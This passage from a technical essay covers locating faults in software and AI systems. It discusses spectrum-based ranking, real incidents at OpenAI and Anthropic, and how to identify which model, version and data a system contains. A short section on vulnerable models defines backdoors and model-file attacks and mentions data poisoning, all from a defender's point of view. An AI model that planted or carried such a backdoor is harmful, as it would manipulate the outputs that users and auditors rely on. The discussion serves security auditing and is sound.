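A minimal set that lies entirely in the library is strong evidence about the trigger, with the same limit as the replacement test. In Zeller's other case study, the search happened to end at the fault itself. A new release of DDD crashed when a user named a nonexistent file, and the search led to a line that used a pointer before the program had initialized it. Someone still had to read that line and GDB's new sentence to see that the first was a fault and the second was harmless.

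### Ranking code by its part in failing tests

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs no earlier version that worked. It records which parts of a program each test executes, and ranks the parts by how closely their use goes along with failure. A widely used formula is Ochiai, which biologists used before software engineers did:

score = *f* / √((*f* + *m*) × (*f* + *p*))

Here *f* is the number of failing tests that execute the part, *m* the number of failing tests that miss it, and *p* the number of passing tests that execute it. A part scores 1 if every failing test executes it and no passing test does.

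Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009), in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, work through a program that should sort fractions by size. Its fault is in the block that swaps two fractions, which exchanges the numerators but forgets the denominators. They divide the program into five blocks and run it on six lists, where 1 means that the run executed the block:

| List | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 (swap) | Block 5 (comparison) | Result |
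|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 2/1, 1/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| 4/1, 2/2, 0/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Passes |
| **Ochiai score** | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | |

One failing run and two passing runs execute the swap block, so its score is 1 / √(1 × 3), or 0.58. This puts the faulty block first, but not by much. If the comparison function came from a library, it would score 0.50 even with no defect, because the program calls it for every list of two or more fractions.

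The fourth list shows how a hidden error weakens the ranking. The faulty swap puts wrong fractions into memory, but later swaps happen to undo the error, so the run passes. If a check inside the program had caught the error and marked the run as failed, the swap block would have scored 0.82 and the comparison 0.71.

A library function at the top of such a ranking gives the engineer a reason to look there first. The ranking does not by itself show that the function caused the failure, because the score measures only association. On their benchmark of small C programs, Abreu and colleagues could rule out more than 80% of the blocks on average. Finding faults is harder in real projects. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) tested five formulas on 310 real Python bugs. One of the formulas, Ochiai, ranked a faulty line (one that the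 official fix changed) first for 16% of the bugs and in the top ten for 51%. Only one test failed for 72% of the bugs, which leaves many lines with the same score. A ranker trained on faults in other projects put a faulty line first for 29% of the bugs, compared with an average of 15% for the five formulas.

In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), the best predictor of whether the fault could be located was the number of statements that shared the faulty statement's score. A library and the code that calls it often run in the same tests, and then no formula based on counts of passing and failing tests can separate them. Teams also often set their coverage tools to record only their own lines, so the library cannot appear in the ranking.

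A test that stops early can also hide a fault. Many tests make several checks in sequence and end at the first one that fails, so the code after that check never runs. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out that if no other test reaches that code, its Ochiai score is 0 even if it is faulty.

Code associated with a failure did not necessarily cause it, so Navaratnarajah and colleagues test for cause by altering pieces of code and watching whether the failure changes. On a standard set of Java bugs, their tool ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than existing tools that also alter code. Such experiments can mislead, because a drastic alteration may remove a failure only by stopping the program from reaching the faulty line.

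### Five conditions and the argument for transfer

All these methods turn the result of a test into a claim about a component. The step from one to the other is safe only under certain conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A mistake that can follow without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known parts | The investigator knows which components and versions were running when the failure occurred | Clearing a library after testing a version that the customer never used |
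| A stated requirement | Each part has a description of what it should do | Blaming GDB for a reworded sentence |
| A repeatable test | The same versions and input give the same result, or at least a stable failure rate | Taking a lucky pass for a good version |
| Replacement of one part at a time | The investigator can exchange a component and keep the rest fixed | Crediting the library update when the operating system changed too |
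| Effects that can be separated | The investigator can tell what each part contributes to the failure | Blaming whichever of two interacting parts she replaced first |

The case for using these methods on AI systems can be set out in three steps:

1. When a system meets the five conditions well enough, the methods can support a verdict that a particular component is at fault.
2. AI systems built from other parties' components meet the five conditions well enough.
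3. Therefore the methods can support such verdicts about AI systems.

People will mostly disagree about the second step, and about what "well enough" means there. It must mean something less than perfectly, because ordinary software does not meet the conditions perfectly either.

To trace a failure to one component, engineers need to know which version of each component was running. Two computers that install the same program a week apart may get different library versions if the manifest allows a range. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of each installed package. It doesn't cover remote services, which their operators can change at any time without changing the name or address.

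**A stated requirement.** Many libraries' documentation covers only the common cases. Nobody had promised DDD's developers that GDB would keep the wording of a sentence meant for human readers. When the documentation doesn't cover a case, engineers argue from convention, or the two teams negotiate about who will change.

**A repeatable test.** Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The cause may be timing, a slow network or the order in which the tests run. A language model that picks its words partly at random also gives varying results. The methods can still work because, as the calculation for bisection showed, repeated runs can make an unreliable test usable if the failure rate is stable and not too low.

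Engineers can trace a failure by replacing one part at a time, but a customer of a closed service usually cannot install last month's version of it. The customer can substitute a stub or a competing service, but either differs from the original in many ways at once. Even with all the source code, Zeller found that most of the combinations of old and new GDB code he first tried could not be tested.

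Couder describes a merge in which one branch changes what a function does while the other adds new calls to it. Each branch works and Git finds no conflicting lines, yet the merged program fails. Bisection then identifies the merge as the first bad commit, which may lead people to suspect a careless merge. An engineer can still read the two code changes separately. Fine-tuning is harder to separate from the base model because it can alter the same weights that the base model's developer set.

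These breaches support a modest version of the argument. A system can fail to meet any one of the conditions and still allow a sound verdict if the investigator can work around the problem. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies the same formulas that rank lines of code to systems of several AI agents, so researchers already rely on some version of the transfer from code to AI systems.

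When one of these conditions fails, the usual workaround depends on the others holding. Repeating a flaky test helps only if the versions stay the same between runs. Recording a closed service's replies helps only if there is a requirement to compare them with. A flaky test is an inconvenience in a program with pinned libraries and clear documentation. But if the supplier may also have changed the service between runs, and nobody has written down the correct answer, an engineer may be unable to tell a fault from ordinary variation, however many times she runs the test.

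## Faults in the code and hardware that run a model

The claim that AI systems meet the five conditions well enough is most plausible for the ordinary software around the weights. People wrote that software line by line, and most of it comes in packages with version numbers and documentation. Whoever runs it can usually replace a package, or even a chip, without changing the weights.

### A leak through a shared connection

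On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to a defect in redis-py, an open-source library. ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user data in Redis, a fast temporary store, and used redis-py to connect to it. The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them for different requests.

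If a server asked for Ann's data and cancelled the request before collecting the reply, the library put the connection back into the pool with the reply still waiting in it. The next request to use that connection might be for Ben's data, and it could collect Ann's instead. Usually the leftover reply was of the wrong type and the server reported an error, but sometimes the type matched and Ben saw Ann's details. OpenAI found that payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window may have been visible to someone else.

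OpenAI inherited the fault, but its own engineers triggered it with a server change at 1 a.m. on 20 March that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. A replacement test on the server code would have attributed the fault to this change, because restoring the old code would have made the leak rare again, though it might not have ended it. OpenAI could not rule out a few misaddressed emails before that day. It sent the library's maintainers a patch and added checks to its own system to confirm that data from the store belongs to the user who asked for it. If those checks had existed earlier, the same library fault would probably have caused only error messages.

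This case meets the second condition unusually well. Nobody needs a written specification to know that Ben's request should return Ben's data.

### Versions that have to match

Many failures occur because two components are incompatible, even though neither contains defective code. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines 446 dependency problems in software for deep learning, the training and use of large neural networks. The paper sorts the software and hardware into layers. The application is at the top, above libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which supply the standard operations of neural networks. The next layer contains the programming language's runtime and drivers such as CUDA, which lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). The operating system and the hardware are at the bottom.

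In one of the 446 problems studied, a developer installed TensorFlow 1.2 on a machine whose graphics card had a compute capability (Nvidia's number for the features a card supports) of 2.1. That version required at least 3.0, so it did not recognise the card. Both products worked as documented, but the developer had combined them against a documented requirement. Violated constraints of this kind, mostly between software versions, caused 79.8% of the problems, and a bug inside one dependency caused 11.9%.

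The error message is a poor guide to the source of such a problem. In 227 cases (50.9%), one dependency introduced the problem and another exposed it. For example, 60 problems that began in CUDA or in cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, appeared as errors in TensorFlow. Only 74 of the 446 reports gave a suspected source. Developers solved 62 of the problems by changing the application, although none had started there.

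The study covers an earlier generation of software. Its Stack Overflow posts, which supply 326 of the 446 cases, date from 2021 or before, and nearly half of all the problems appeared in TensorFlow. The researchers also kept only reports that mentioned a version number, which probably raised the share of version conflicts. When two versions conflict, the choice of which one "introduced" the problem is partly a matter of convention. Huang and colleagues counted one dependency where participants in the discussion blamed it, and otherwise counted all those involved.

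For the application, a version clash is an extrinsic bug, so deep-learning projects should have more extrinsic bugs than other projects. Jahan, Shah and Rahman tested this in *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), using two samples of 385 bug reports and the criteria of Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues. They labelled 40% of the deep-learning bugs extrinsic, compared with 10.65% of the bugs in other Python software. The share was 82% for GPU bugs, but that figure appears to rest on only 17 bugs, 14 of them extrinsic.

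Some of the labels are debatable. One of their examples of an extrinsic bug is a translation model that fails on a computer's second GPU because the model and its data end up on different GPUs. They attribute this to the hardware, but software controls which GPU holds the data.

Jahan and colleagues also ran four tools that rank a project's source files by how likely each is to contain a reported bug. They scored the tools by mean average precision, which is 1 if the files that developers changed to fix the bug always come first. On deep-learning projects, the best tool scored 0.486 for intrinsic bugs and 0.334 for extrinsic ones. For an extrinsic bug, even a tool with a perfect score would direct an auditor to where the project adapted to the problem, not to its source.

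### Bugs in the programs that run language models

An inference engine is the program in the serving stack that loads a language model's weights and computes its output. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs from five open-source engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. They attributed 41% of the causes to the engine's own functions, 29% to its environment and 23% to configuration. Over a third of the bugs did not crash the engine, and some of these produced garbled, repetitive or inconsistent text.

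The symptom gives some indication of the cause. The environment accounts for 35% of the causes of crashes. It accounts for only 10% of the causes of unexpected output, and mistakes in the engine's own functions account for 61%. An auditor who sees garbled text rather than a crash should therefore suspect the engine's code before its drivers.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users reported to the developers of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. It attributed about 45% to the user's environment, 25% to the user's settings or usage, and only 14% to software defects. Even among the 239 reports of wrong output, incompatible dependencies were the largest single cause (67 cases). Another 41 came from defects in the tokenizer or related text handling.

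Much of the difference probably comes from who reported the problems, which problems they reported, and where. Liu, Zhang and colleagues excluded problems caused by users' mistakes, while Yu and colleagues included them. Neither set of percentages gives the odds for a new failure in a product that a professional team runs.

None of the categories Yu and colleagues use covers a defect in the learned weights, so their data cannot support their conclusion that the main reliability problems do not come from flaws in the models themselves. They traced every report of wrong output to software, hardware, settings, number formats or damaged files. Bad training can also make a model produce nonsense, but they would have had to put a report of that kind under another heading or leave it out of the sample.

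The engine relies on GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on the chip. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 issues from seven kernel libraries and placed 60.33% of the causes in compilers, build systems or the runtime environment rather than in the kernel code. That figure can't be read as the share of inherited faults, because the compiler category includes compilers that the libraries themselves contain, and one of the seven, Triton, is largely a compiler. The runtime environment is more clearly outside the libraries and accounts for a third.

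The cases in this study closely resemble those from ordinary software. In one, a kernel failed although the computer had a suitable version of CUDA, 11.6. The installed copy of PyTorch had been built for CUDA 11.3. The user installed a copy built for 11.6 and ran the same input again, and the kernel worked. This replacement test showed that neither the GPU nor the kernel was at fault.

A kernel in the xFormers library also had the kind of error that destroyed Ariane 5. It stored the number of remaining positions in a text as a 16-bit integer. Very long inputs overflowed that integer, and the kernel returned NaN ("not a number") values. In one image-generation program, this could turn the pictures black.

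A third case resembles the `memcpy` change that distorted the sound in Adobe's Flash player. FlashInfer, a library that helps pick a model's next token (the piece of text produced at each step), passed the same variable as both input and output to a function from Nvidia's CUB library, which requires separate storage for the two. FlashInfer sometimes returned tokens that did not exist in the model's vocabulary, but its maintainer could not reproduce the failure at first. Developers then compared the failing CUDA installation with the working one and found that only the failing one selected the CUB operation with this restriction. The fault was FlashInfer's own, although it appeared only with a particular version of Nvidia's software.

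Mistakes in calling other people's code are common in this layer. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) found that interface misuse was the leading cause of bugs in both libraries examined, accounting for 48% of bugs in vLLM and 32% in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. So a failure inside a call to a dependency may well be the caller's own fault.

### The same weights in two programs

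An engineer can test a serving stack by running the same weights in a second one and comparing the answers. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model a word problem about the total cost of a sandwich order. The model answered $29, the correct total, when run in Transformers, and $100 when run in a faulty version of vLLM. Both runs used the same weights, so the weights cannot have caused the difference.

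Some layers of Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent text, but the vLLM developers mistakenly applied that window to every layer. Accuracy on a standard test of everyday reasoning fell by nearly 30%. No error message appeared, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved bugs of this silent kind in the engines vLLM and SGLang. In over 60% of cases, developers switched settings on and off or wrote a minimal example that reproduced the bug. In about half, they compared the engine with another program, and some bisected the engine's versions. The previous section describes the same methods, which developers applied here to the software around a neural network.

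Comparing only the final answers leaves the search very wide, so Ekka compares the numbers inside the two programs as well. It uses AI agents to work out which part of one program corresponds to which part of the other. It then has to separate real faults from rounding, because engines save time and memory by computing with fewer digits. For each pair of parts, it calculates an error ratio:

error ratio = distance of the tested program from the exact result / distance of the reference program from the exact result

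The "exact" result comes from running the reference program at full precision. Suppose that result is 2.000 and the reference program gives 2.004 at low precision. If the tested program gives 2.005, the ratio of the two errors is 0.005 / 0.004 = 1.25. This is below the cut-off of 1.5, so Ekka treats the difference as rounding. A result of 2.060 would give a ratio of 15, well above the cut-off. In the researchers' tests, 99% of the correct parts stayed below about 1.4, while the faulty parts ranged from 3 to over 1,000. A faulty part passes wrong numbers to later parts, so Ekka looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high.

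On 17 known bugs, Ekka listed the faulty part among its top three suspects in 80% of first attempts, at a cost of about $30 each. It also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and the developers confirmed them. The researchers tested only bugs they could reproduce and left out 24 others, mostly because the models were too large or needed hardware they did not have. Gu and colleagues also say that the method is not suited to timing problems or corrupted hardware, because these leave no stable difference to follow.

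The method depends on a trustworthy reference program. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which a fast kernel disagreed with a simple reference calculation because of rounding error in the reference. About 19% of the causes in Gu and colleagues' study were rounding effects with no mistake in the logic. Whether a rounding difference counts as a fault depends on how much variation the requirement allows.

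### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was giving worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three separate bugs in the serving stack:

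| | Routing error | Output corruption | Wrong token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both) |
| What happened | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious mistakes in code | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
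| Amazon's and Google's platforms | Very few requests | None | None |
| Remedy | Corrected routing, from 4 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped that day, but the defect was already more than three weeks old. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

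The third bug had a longer history. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software then selects one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software should always select the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped that token, and they added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA, the compiler that translates the program into instructions for the TPU, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is 0.4005, which a 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. One step computes the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.4005. The next step keeps only tokens whose probability reaches that maximum, but it uses the 16-bit value. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4005,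 it discards the most probable token.

In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the selection code to remove the mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. That exposed a second defect, which the workaround had hidden for eight months. The defect was in approximate top-k, an operation the TPU software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The operation may make small errors among the least probable tokens, but for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) it returned completely wrong results.

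The failure was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result changed depending on which operations ran before or after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent it to the XLA team for TPUs. Anthropic then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

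### Whose fault was each bug?

The routing error was Anthropic's own fault, and every firm whose product used the API inherited it. The output corruption was also Anthropic's own fault, because its engineers had deployed the setting that caused it. However, that setting involved a performance optimisation, and the post does not say who wrote the optimisation.

The precision mismatch arose because Anthropic's code wrongly assumed that every step used the same precision. The programmer who misjudged numpy's `arange` made the same kind of mistake. An option that is on by default allows the compiler to use extra precision. In 2024 the engineers treated the mismatch as a compiler bug to work around, but they later found that the compiler was behaving as intended.

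The defect in approximate top-k was inherited from the compiler. The evidence is good, because the small program contained little of Anthropic's code and the operation violated its specification by dropping the most probable token. But a bisection of Anthropic's code would have ended at the August rewrite, which repaired a real defect. Reverting the rewrite would have made the failure disappear by bringing back the workaround, so an auditor who stopped there would have blamed the rewrite instead of the compiler.

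It is unclear whether the compiler fault affected Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspected that it had reached some Sonnet 4 requests but could not reproduce it there, and rolled back the change as a precaution. Users' complaints are not enough to show whether it did, because the routing error and the output corruption were harming the same model in the same weeks. An improvement after the rollback would not prove much either, because Anthropic was fixing the other two bugs at about the same time.

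A customer's one useful test was to send the same prompts through Google's platform, because the output corruption and the compiler fault occurred only on Anthropic's own API. Consistently better answers from Google's platform would have pointed to a fault in the serving stack. But the customer would have needed many prompts to see a difference, and would have had to assume that both platforms ran the same weights. Even Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's engineers also had limited access to users' conversations, which made failing examples harder to find.

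### Harness changes that looked like a worse model

A fault in the harness can be just as hard to tell from a fault in the model. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of four tools for building or running AI agents, the most common symptom was a silent error (108 issues), where the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. Other bugs at this boundary are easy to notice. In one, the LangChain framework stopped because it could not parse a model's reply, "Assistant, how can I help you today?", just as DDD had failed when it could not parse GDB's new sentence.

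In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but Anthropic says that its API and the software that runs the model were not involved.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers from high to medium, because long reasoning had made the program appear frozen. Users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The setting worked as intended and no component was defective, but Anthropic later decided that the designers had chosen the wrong balance between speed and quality. Whether this was a fault depends on what the company had promised its users.

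On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model therefore carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

This bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it because their internal setup differed from the public one. An unrelated experiment on the internal servers interfered, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause. Even a company that made all the parts can therefore fail to meet the first of the five conditions, knowing which parts were running.

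The third change was an addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of tests had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

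This is the replacement test applied to a line of a prompt. It works because a prompt, unlike a set of weights, has parts that an engineer can remove separately. Anthropic says that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it may have been harmless without them. In that case it was part of an interaction fault, like change 3 in Zeller's example, and removing another line might also have helped. The 3% comes from a single test and doesn't measure how much worse users' results were or how much of the decline came from this line.

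Anthropic made all three changes itself. A firm that had built a product on the Claude Agent SDK inherited their effects and might reasonably have suspected the model. It could have sent some of the same tasks straight to the API, which was unaffected. Better results there would have suggested that the weights were not the cause. They would not have shown which of the three changes was responsible, because bypassing the harness removes its settings, memory and prompt all at once.

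## Identifying which model, version and data a system contains

An outside auditor usually knows less about a system's parts than Anthropic knew about those of Claude Code. To run a replacement test on the insurer's claims assistant, she needs to know which base model and version the contractor started from, what data it added, and whether the hosting company runs the resulting model. These facts make up the first of the five conditions, known parts. A lockfile records most of this information for software libraries, but few projects keep a similar record for models.

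### Models as dependencies

Yasmin and colleagues coined the term "Software Dependencies 2.0" for dependencies whose behaviour comes from learned parameters instead of source code. A team that uses one also has to manage the steps that adapt the model and its interactions with other models. They contrast these dependencies with ordinary libraries, using their sample of 401 open-source projects:

| | Library | Pretrained model |
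|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A manifest lists the direct dependencies | 58.9% of projects name their models only in the source code; 21.2% list all of them outside it |
| Version | A lockfile can record the exact version | 12% of projects state a version, always in the source code |
| Interface | Fixed functions; swapping one library for another is rare | A short loading call; a related model often fits after a change of name, but may behave differently |

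A typical program loads a model with a line such as `from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`, which downloads it from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, so the model's maker can replace the weights without changing the name. Unless the developer adds a `revision` setting that names one version, the program downloads the current one. Two copies of the same program can therefore run different weights.

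Even an auditor who reads the source code carefully may not be able to identify the model. In 149 of the 401 projects, the developers had made some models interchangeable. One of these, UMR, accepts any of four image models as a setting at startup. The auditor can tell from the code which models could have run, but needs the settings or logs from the day of the failure to know which one did.

The projects in this sample mostly use small, older models that anyone can download. A company that pays for a hosted model may keep better records, or worse ones if, for instance, its code requests the model by a name that the supplier always points to the newest version.

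### Models that accumulate

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects to see how their use of models changes over time. They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, starting when each project first used a model. Models changed in 14.4% of the pairs and libraries in 38.1%.

Part of this gap comes from how the study counted changes. Version updates made up 39% of the library changes, but the study had no such category for models. It counted a model change only when a model's name appeared more or less often in the code, so it missed any case where a maker replaced the weights behind an unchanged name. The true rate of change may therefore be higher than 14.4%, and an auditor who compares two releases in the same way will miss the same kind of replacement.

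Projects rarely remove models. Additions made up 89% of the model changes, compared with 38% of the library changes. Where the use of models grew, the typical project line ended with twice as many uses as it began with, and 41% of the growing lines never removed one. (An addition can be a new model or an existing one that the code now loads in another place.)

Some of the models named in a system's code are used only for testing. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the model changes, and 107 of those were made to fill a gap in testing. One project, for example, added several multilingual models to check how its software splits text in nine African languages. A list of model names taken from the code can therefore include models that have nothing to do with a failure. The change history often doesn't show which ones these are, because developers documented only 38% of the model changes, compared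 with 67% in a sample of library changes.

Problems with models also seem to stay open longer. In the earlier study *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 8,373 issues from 31 projects and found 840 that concerned the reuse of a model. They compared 401 closed issues about models with 401 other closed issues from the same projects. The model issues took an average of 40 days to close, compared with 26 for the others. This is weak evidence about repair times because the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), a few very slow issues raise the average, and the sample includes questions and feature requests as well as bugs.

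None of these studies separates faults that came with a model from faults that developers made while adapting it. An older study, Pan, Biswas and colleagues (2022), *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language…*, defined bugs to include both and counted them together. It collected 984 bugs from the repositories of 11 language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In one case, a developer fine-tuned a multilingual model to translate Spanish into English, and it handled long sentences well but translated short ones into Arabic. Spanish and English examples alone would hardly explain the Arabic, so an investigator's best clue would be the identity of the base model and the languages in its training data.

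### Unsafe files and faulty behaviour

A model can also arrive with a defect that has nothing to do with what it learned. Hugging Face shows warnings from a security company, Protect AI, which scans the models on the site. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that these scans had flagged. "Vulnerable" covers three kinds of threat here:

- **Deserialization:** the model file contains code that runs when a program opens it. Python's pickle format, which many model files use, allows this.
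- **Backdoor:** someone has altered the structure of the model's calculation so that certain inputs produce manipulated outputs.
- **Runtime:** the model contains unsafe operations that run while it computes an answer.

A scan for these threats does not test whether the model learned the right thing. The insurer's model could pass the scan and still quote £5,000 to Polish customers. A file that steals passwords could also contain a model that quotes every amount correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data to change what a model learns.

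Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appear by name in the code of at least one GitHub project. As with a vulnerable library, a name in the code does not prove that the program loads the model. The most frequently named one is a tiny test model that developers use mainly in automated checks. In a smaller sample, Nguyen and colleagues looked for code that loads a flagged model in a way relevant to its flag. In 553 of the 554 places they found, the code used a loading method that has no protection or left the protection off. They did not run the programs, so these are possible rather than confirmed routes for an attack.

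The study also traced which models were built from others, using the tags in which uploaders name the model they started from (the parent). Among the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent. The study reports 57 cases in which the parent was also flagged. The text counts these as 57 of the 3,765 children (1.5%), but the summary table appears to count them as 57 of the 530 different parents (10.8%). The study also found that 136 flagged models had 419 children in total, of which 43 (10.3%) were flagged.

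These figures do not measure how often children inherit a defect. Malicious code in a parent's file can run when somebody opens the file to fine-tune the model, but it is not part of the weights, and saving the fine-tuned weights normally writes a new file without it. Children more often keep the parent's risky file format than its malicious code. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, has 24 fine-tuned children, and only four of them use SafeTensors, a format that stores the numbers without any code. The scanner had not covered most of the 24, so some defects may have gone unnoticed. Learned behaviour, by contrast, can pass to a child through the weights even if the child's file is safe to open.

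### Bills of materials for AI

The parent tags are voluntary and don't cover data. A bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components with their versions and suppliers, gives a fuller record. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. A bill of materials for a model can record its maker, version, licence, parent model, training datasets, test results, known limits and file hash.

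A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can use it to confirm that the contractor and the hosting company have the same file. She can't learn from it how the file was made. In the toy model with one weight, two different training histories ended at 4.25, so files containing only that number would have the same hash.

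Readers therefore have to trust whoever filled in the entries on parent models and data. These entries can also be too general to explain a failure. A bill for the claims assistant might list the old correspondence as one dataset, without showing that every Polish letter in it came from a customer without the add-on. The bill may also leave out the prompts and the hosting company's settings, and the contractor cannot list training data that the base model's developer has never disclosed.

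In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that AI bills of materials were still at an early stage in recording security and provenance. They see no system for models as mature as the vulnerability scanners and lockfiles that developers use for libraries. None of the code patterns they extracted included a check of a flagged model's origin or integrity before the program loaded it. They propose vulnerability records for models, which would accompany the bill of materials as VEX statements do for software. Yasmin and colleagues want standard lockfiles for models, and bills of materials that also record fine-tuning settings and lineage.

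### Inferring a model's parent

When records are missing or doubtful, the auditor can look for evidence of parentage in the model itself. If she can only send it prompts, she can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent and of unrelated models. Suppose the contractor's model chooses the same next word as the suspected parent on 71% of her prompts, but agrees with each of 20 unrelated models on at most 52%. This suggests that the contractor's model and the suspected parent are related, but it does not show which came first or whether both descend from a third model. A model trained on another model's answers may also resemble that model without sharing any of its weights.

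*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured the distance between the outputs of 13 language models. Models from the same family usually produced more similar text than models of the same size, but an early GPT-4 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo were far apart although OpenAI made both. Serving software can also make a model harder to identify. The outputs of one company's hosted version of Meta's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's own weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

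A maker can make its model easier to identify by planting a fingerprint in it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) distinguishes active fingerprinting, such as fine-tuning a model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, from passive fingerprinting, which relies on patterns already in the model's text. An active fingerprint is stronger evidence if it survives later fine-tuning, but it is available only if the maker planted it.

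An auditor with access to both models' weights can run a much stronger test. Each layer of a neural network contains many processing units whose order is arbitrary, because training from a random start could have put any unit in any position. If two models are independent, the tenth unit of one has no particular relation to the tenth unit of the other. The auditor can measure how well the units match in their existing order, then randomly shuffle one model's units 99 times, measuring the match after each shuffle. If the units match better in their existing order than after any shuffle, the models are probably related, since independent models would produce that result only about once in 100 tests.

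Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units without changing its answers, so the auditor has to match them to a candidate model's units before comparing the two. She also needs the right candidate, which may be hard to find among millions of public models. A test that identifies the base model still does not show what data the contractor used.

### Testing whether a host runs the model it names

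Even if the records are accurate and the contractor's file is the right one, the hosting company might run something else, such as a compressed version or a cheaper model, and the insurer sees only the text it produces. The same weights can give different answers to the same request, so one odd answer doesn't prove that the model is different, and the test has to compare many answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a two-sample problem. The user collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether both groups could have come from the same source. They measure the similarity of two answers by how many positions contain the same character or token, and then calculate:

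distance = average similarity within the trusted group + average similarity within the host's group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

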